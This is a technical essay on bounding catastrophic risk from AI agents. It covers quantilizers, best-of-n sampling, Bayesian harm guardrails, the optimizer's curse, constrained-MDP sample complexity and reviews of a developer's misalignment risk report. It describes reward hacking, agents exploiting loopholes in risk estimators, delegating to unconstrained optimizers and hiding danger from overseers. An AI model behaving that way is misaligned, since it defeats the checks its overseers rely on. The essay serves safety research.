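Everitt and colleagues study agents that see a false reward in some states. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can stay in any state. If at most 0.1% of states show a false reward, an agent that explores every state and then picks at random among those with an observed reward of at least 0.97 loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with the best policy. An agent that always seeks the highest observed reward can lose almost 1 per step.

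### Repeated use

MIRI's announcement acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the agent chooses among the same 1,000 actions on each of 100 days. Quantilizing each day separately with q = 0.1 earns 95.05 a day. If each day's cost depends only on that day's action, the total expected cost stays within ten times that of the base distribution. (The chance of at least one catastrophe still grows with every draw.)

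But some harms come from a combination of actions, such as ordering two chemicals that are each harmless alone. When each day's action is drawn separately, the caps multiply, so a particular pair of actions on two given days can become 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a particular sequence over all 100 days can become 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

The agent could instead draw once from the best 10% of complete 100-day plans. No plan would then become more than ten times as likely, so the probability of harm would rise at most tenfold, whatever combination of actions causes it. But in a plan of 100 random actions, good and bad choices mostly cancel out, so even the best 10% of plans earn only about 55 a day, and the agent gives up most of the gain in return for the stronger guarantee.

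If costs add up over steps, a designer can cap the occupation measure so that the agent's x(s, a) never exceeds 1/q times the base policy's. These caps and the balance equations again give a linear program. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same ratio of occupation measures. It trains agents for the worst case and uses a neural network to estimate how much more often they visit each state-action pair than a reference policy does.

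Everitt and colleagues avoid repeated draws by having the agent choose one state and stay there. Where that is impossible, they draw from a set of whole policies that earn their rewards in different states, because otherwise many of the policies could exploit the same error. They describe this version as impractical because of the data and computation it needs.

### A base distribution that is safe and still useful

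The guarantee is only relative to the base distribution. If that distribution causes a catastrophe 5% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause one up to 50% of the time. Taylor et al. consider this the main problem. The designer needs a distribution that is safe to sample from but whose best 1% of actions will probably solve the task. The harder the task, the less likely ordinary behaviour is to include a solution. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the method to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from.

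A base distribution that seems neutral can be unsafe. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, while many others lead to a single corrupt state whose observed reward is 1 but whose true reward is 0. Choosing uniformly among actions almost always leads to the corrupt state, whereas choosing uniformly between the two states leads there half the time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, among other decision rules. A uniform distribution lacks the extra weight on normal behaviour that was supposed to make bizarre plans unlikely.

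Human behaviour is the usual proposal for the base distribution, but it has a subtler problem. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden cost of 100. Copying people then does no harm on average. A quantilizer might happen to select only the harmful actions, for an average loss of 100. This is within the cost limit, because the limit does not count the benefits that had offset the costs. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, and the designer knows only that they are acceptable on average under the base distribution, exact imitation is the only policy with any guarantee. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited but hidden costs are not.

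Carey also tested quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. For example, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and a maximizing agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did clearly better for the hopping robot, with q at 0.01, but somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. The training may explain the worse results, since the networks only approximated the behaviour in the selected demonstrations.

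A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI replies that this is unlikely if such delegation is very rare under the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds other agents. Quantilization caps the probability of building a maximizer at 1/q times the base rate, but that helps little if the base distribution comes from programmers who write optimization software every day.

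### Drawing from a language model

A language model trained on human text provides a base distribution that is easy to sample. To quantilize with q = 0.1, a program could draw 1,000 responses, score them, and pick one at random from the best 100. The caps hold exactly, because on average 1,000 × D(a) of the draws are response a, and each of those draws has at most a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so the total probability of a is at most 10 × D(a).

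Developers more often use *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. The chance that a given response is among the draws is at most n × D(a), so best-of-n has the same probability caps as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that the chance of best-of-n finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. With the 1,000 actions above, best-of-10 has almost the same worst-case risk as the 0.1-quantilizer, just under 1%, but averages 90.96 instead of 95.05.

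Reinforcement learning from human feedback protects less against a single bad response than a quantilizer does. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that the method's ideal policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the response's score and β is again the weight of the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty. If an error raises a response's score by 10β, the odds of that response rise about 22,000-fold. In a quantilizer, no error can raise a response's probability above 1/q times its base probability.

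*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of measures that includes both approaches. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between two distributions, while the quantilizer's cap limits the largest ratio. In the example with 1,000 actions, the 0.1-quantilizer has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.3 from the base distribution, but another policy with the same divergence could take the catastrophic action 43% of the time.

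*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) proposes a rule between these two. It penalizes a policy for concentrating on responses that the reference model rarely produces, and clips scores to a fixed range. Like a quantilizer, the resulting policy never chooses responses that score below a threshold, but above the threshold a response's weight grows with its score. Because scores are clipped, no response can become more than 1 + (score range)/β times as likely as under the reference model, where β is the strength of the penalty.

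Sampling takes a lot of compute when q is small, since finding a one-in-a-million response takes about a million draws. A model trained to behave like a quantilizer wouldn't need all those draws, but training one is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

### A smaller q spends more of the protection

Demski and Garrabrant's other concern is that lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the table, going from q = 0.1 to 0.01 adds 4.5 to the average reward and raises the worst-case risk from 1% to 10%. An operator who watches only the reward sees a steady improvement and misses the rising risk.

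A designer who can estimate the loss from a catastrophe can calculate the best q. For a loss of 1,000, q = 0.14 gives the best worst-case average, about 85.9. The best q rises with the loss, and for losses above 50,000 it is 1, which means copying the base distribution. A quantilizer is therefore most useful when hidden costs are moderate, or when the base distribution makes severe ones extremely rare.

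Even the true reward can fall when q gets too small. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on selecting the top fraction of options by an imperfect score. If extreme errors in the score are much more common than extremely good options, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and stricter selection can make the expected result worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, a designer who can measure true reward can search for the peak. This search is much less reliable for avoiding rare catastrophes. At q = 0.1, the catastrophic action in the example has a probability of at most 1%, so 100 test draws would miss it more than a third of the time.

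## An agent that must estimate its own chance of catastrophe

A quantilizer does not need to estimate how dangerous an action is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a *guardrail* that estimates the probability of harm from each action an AI system proposes and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Most of the optimal policies in earlier sections relied on known probabilities. An agent that has to estimate them and uses its whole budget will exceed that budget if it underestimates the risk.

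### The most cautious theory that is still plausible

The guardrail starts with a list of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm for every action. The *prior* is how plausible each theory is before any observations, and Bayes' rule updates it with observations to give the *posterior*. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only this member sees. Always following the most pessimistic member would be safe but would block almost every action, so the guardrail follows the most pessimistic member who is still plausible.

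Suppose three theories remain, and the threshold for harm is 1%:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 20% |

The guardrail keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more plausible ones. With α at 0.1, it keeps A and B and uses the higher of their estimates, which is 0.5%, so it allows the action. With α at 0.04, it also keeps C, which raises the estimate to 20%, so it blocks the action. A plain average over the posterior gives 1.2%, which would also block the action, so a guardrail with a large α can be less cautious than an average.

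If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average as data arrive. The chance that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior stays above α and the guardrail keeps the theory. An action that passes the guardrail then causes harm with probability at most the threshold plus δ.

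The true theory must be on the list, with a prior above zero. Someone also has to specify what counts as harm, and the guardrail has to calculate the posteriors, which is hard for realistic theories. A second version of the bound needs no α, but it holds only after an unknown amount of data and if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent's observations usually don't meet this condition, because they depend on its actions.

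### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has up to ten features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The machine explodes if any single reward is too high, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran each guardrail for 10,000 episodes.

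The 1,024 possible hidden lists are all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent often died when α was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as a plain average over the posterior, which has no such guarantee.

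With a large α, the guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the theory guarantees. But it usually underestimated harm for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, so its good overall record came from the less dangerous actions.

### Later versions of the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" as such a guardrail. This system would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It would apply a threshold and also warn if harm were plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals.

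*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. Its guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set threshold or more. The paper chooses this threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error. A rise of 0.1 takes a probability from 1% to 1.1%, or from 20% to 21.6%, so the rule allows a larger absolute increase where the risk is already high.

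Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically hides danger. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. They argue that both the share and the product are small, but neither the share nor the factor can be calculated directly in practice. The theorem also excludes harm from errors caused by limited data or computing power, which are the errors that matter most when a policy uses its whole budget.

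*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate mobile apps, relies less on accurate probabilities. It trains a model to give riskier actions higher scores, then uses a separate set of examples to choose a cut-off score that meets a given harm budget. The cut-off's reliability depends on how closely those examples resemble the agent's later actions, so *CORA* adjusts it for expected differences.

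### Why a full budget leaves no room for error

In the earlier single-decision example, the risky action has an estimated 4% chance of catastrophe, so the agent takes it with probability 0.25 and uses its full 1% risk budget. If the true chance is 5%, the policy's risk is 1.25%, and if it is 3%, the risk is 0.75%. For any agent that adjusts its policy until the estimated risk equals the budget, the true risk exceeds the budget whenever the estimate is too low, which happens half the time if errors are symmetric. The best deterministic policy always takes the safe action, so it stays within the budget however wrong the 4% estimate is.

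Aiming for a risk below the 1% limit makes the agent less likely to exceed it by mistake. If the errors in its risk estimate follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, aiming for 0.8% reduces the chance of exceeding 1% from 50% to 16%, and aiming for 0.6% reduces it to 2.3%. At the single decision's multiplier of 225, aiming for 0.8% lowers the expected reward by 0.45, from 3.25 to 2.8.

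An operator who makes many such decisions may not want to give up reward to leave slack in the constraint. Symmetric errors cancel out, so the average risk is still 1% even though half of the policies exceed it. But this argument fails if the agent chooses among many policies according to their estimated risk.

### Searching until a policy passes

Suppose a developer with a risk budget of 1% tests each of 100 policies in 500 simulated runs and accepts any policy with at most five catastrophes. If every policy has a true risk of 2%, each has a 6.5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. Any accepted policy has twice the risk the budget allows, even though each test gives an unbiased estimate of risk.

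In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option that looks best is likely to be one whose estimate was too favourable. A reward that rises with risk makes the problem worse, because the highest-reward policies that pass the test will often be those whose risk it underestimated.

A stricter test reduces the number of bad policies that pass, but it also rejects good ones:

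| True risk | Chance of at most 5 catastrophes in 500 runs | Chance of none in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 8% |
| 1% | 62% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 0.004% |

If the developer accepts only policies with no catastrophes, the chance that any of the 100 bad policies passes is 0.4%. But a policy that uses exactly its 1% budget almost never passes either. A policy needs a true risk of around 0.1% to have a better than even chance of passing, so in practice it must leave most of the budget unused.

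Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker expected beforehand. For example, a developer might expect a risk of about 2%, with as much confidence as if 500 earlier runs had produced ten catastrophes. If 500 new runs produce five catastrophes, the combined estimate is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%, and the policy fails. The estimate would fall to 1% only if the new runs produced no catastrophes.

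The guarantee of Bengio and colleagues also holds under this kind of search. In the simulated tests, each new policy brings another chance of a lucky result. Their bound, by contrast, can fail only if the guardrail drops the true theory. Otherwise it holds for every action at once, so comparing more actions does not weaken it. They do not settle how to correct for the errors of a neural network that only approximates the posterior, or how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator. Exploiting them could make the estimates far worse than chance errors would.

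### The data needed to stay inside the limit

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate how much extra data an agent needs to satisfy a cost limit exactly rather than approximately. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities but can sample transitions from a simulator. It must find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. The policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε under *relaxed feasibility*, but not at all under *strict feasibility*.

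For a problem with S states, A actions and a discount factor of γ, the required number of samples is, apart from constants and logarithms:

- relaxed: SA / [(1 − γ)³ε²],
- strict: SA / [(1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²].

Here ζ is the *Slater constant*, the largest slack that any policy can achieve. Solving the relaxed problem takes no more data than solving an MDP without a limit. The algorithm loosens the limit slightly before looking for the best policy in the relaxed problem, but tightens it in the strict problem.

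The extra factors come from the key inequality in the section on the long-running machine. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. Applying the inequality to the policy with slack ζ then shows that the multiplier is at most 1/[(1 − γ)ζ]. Tightening the limit by ε(1 − γ)ζ therefore lowers the reward by at most ε, but the agent must estimate costs to within roughly ε(1 − γ)ζ, which is much smaller than ε. Since halving an error takes four times as much data, replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ζ in the relaxed formula gives the strict one.

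Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With a 1% budget for catastrophe, ζ is at most 0.01 because no policy has a risk below zero, so the factor 1/ζ² alone is at least 10,000. Problems where a catastrophe can happen only once may be easier than this worst case.

Later work finds the same pattern in other settings. For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* also tightens the limit, by εζ/32, and the data needed again grows with 1/(ε²ζ²). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers agents that learn from their own H-step runs instead of a simulator. They need about SAH³/ε² samples for the relaxed problem and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one.

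However, learning from real runs is a poor way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because an agent with a true risk of 1% would cause five catastrophes on average in 500 runs. Other evidence, such as near misses, can at least inform the guardrail's theories.

### One allowance for many tasks

The total risk can be high even if the agent estimates the risk of each task perfectly. If an agent takes the full 1% risk it is allowed on each of 100 independent tasks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In the slot machine test, the agent often died at a threshold of 10% even when its guardrail knew the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that taking a 10% risk at each of 25 steps leads to death 93% of the time.

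If the 100 tasks all depend on the same flaw, they may fail together. The chance of any catastrophe could then be as low as 1%, but if one happened, all 100 tasks would fail. The expected number of catastrophes is one in both cases.

A designer can instead set one limit on the total risk and divide it among the tasks. Dividing 1% equally among 100 tasks gives each 0.01%, and the chance of any catastrophe stays just under 1%. If each task is the single decision from before, total expected reward falls from 325 to 102.25, barely more than the 100 the agent would earn by never taking the risky action. When tasks differ, the designer can use risk allocation, as in the Mars section, instead of an equal split.

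Bengio and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for the whole deployment because many acceptable releases could add up to a large effect. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and these increases added up, the odds would grow 148-fold, raising a background risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. They suggest dividing that overall budget by setting a fixed threshold for each release or keeping a running total. They leave for future work whether the total should reset after each episode.

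An early proposal on an internet forum applied the idea of a shared total to human extinction, using tradeable "risk contracts" similar to carbon emission permits. Everyone alive in 2016 might receive an allowance of 10⁻¹⁵, for a worldwide total of about 7 in a million. Anyone who wanted to run a dangerous experiment would have to buy enough allowances to cover its risk. The builders of an AI system would give it part of their own allowance, and the system would have to do the same for any successor it built. If each successor got half as much as its predecessor, and each halving of risk took one more unit of safety work, the total work would grow with the square of the number of generations.

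The proposal permanently subtracts each risk from the budget, whatever the outcome. One critic argued that the budget should refill after a success, because a risk that someone has survived did no harm. But if the agent with 100 tasks got a fresh 1% after every success, its overall chance of catastrophe would go back to 63%.

The critic's stronger objection was that nobody can measure a probability as small as 10⁻¹², especially if the danger comes from conflict, where it is hard to tell even whether threatening an opponent raises or lowers the chance of war. Testing alone can't establish such a figure. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent runs without a catastrophe, and showing that it is below 10⁻¹² takes about 3 trillion.

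The proposal's author replied that an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe is enough, and that rocket engineers calculate failure rates to decide how many backup components they need. Another participant answered that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had also calculated that its risk was low before it collapsed in 1998. This participant warned that people who measure risk with a model tend to take more of the risks that the model leaves out. The rocket engineers' method works best for familiar parts that fail independently, and is much harder to apply to an AI system that might find new ways to cause harm.

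A shared budget also doesn't remove errors that the agents have in common. If 100 agents use the same estimator and it understates every risk by a factor of three, a total budget of 1% allows a true risk of about 3%.

### How well developers can measure the risk now

The AI company Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suggests that developers are far from being able to enforce a 1% limit on catastrophic risk. It states its main conclusions about misalignment in words, calling severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". To enforce a 1% limit, the company would have to be able to tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

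Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these claims in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A low estimate is only weak evidence of safety if the methods would produce one even when the risk was higher. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

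A second team, METR, had access to much more internal data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
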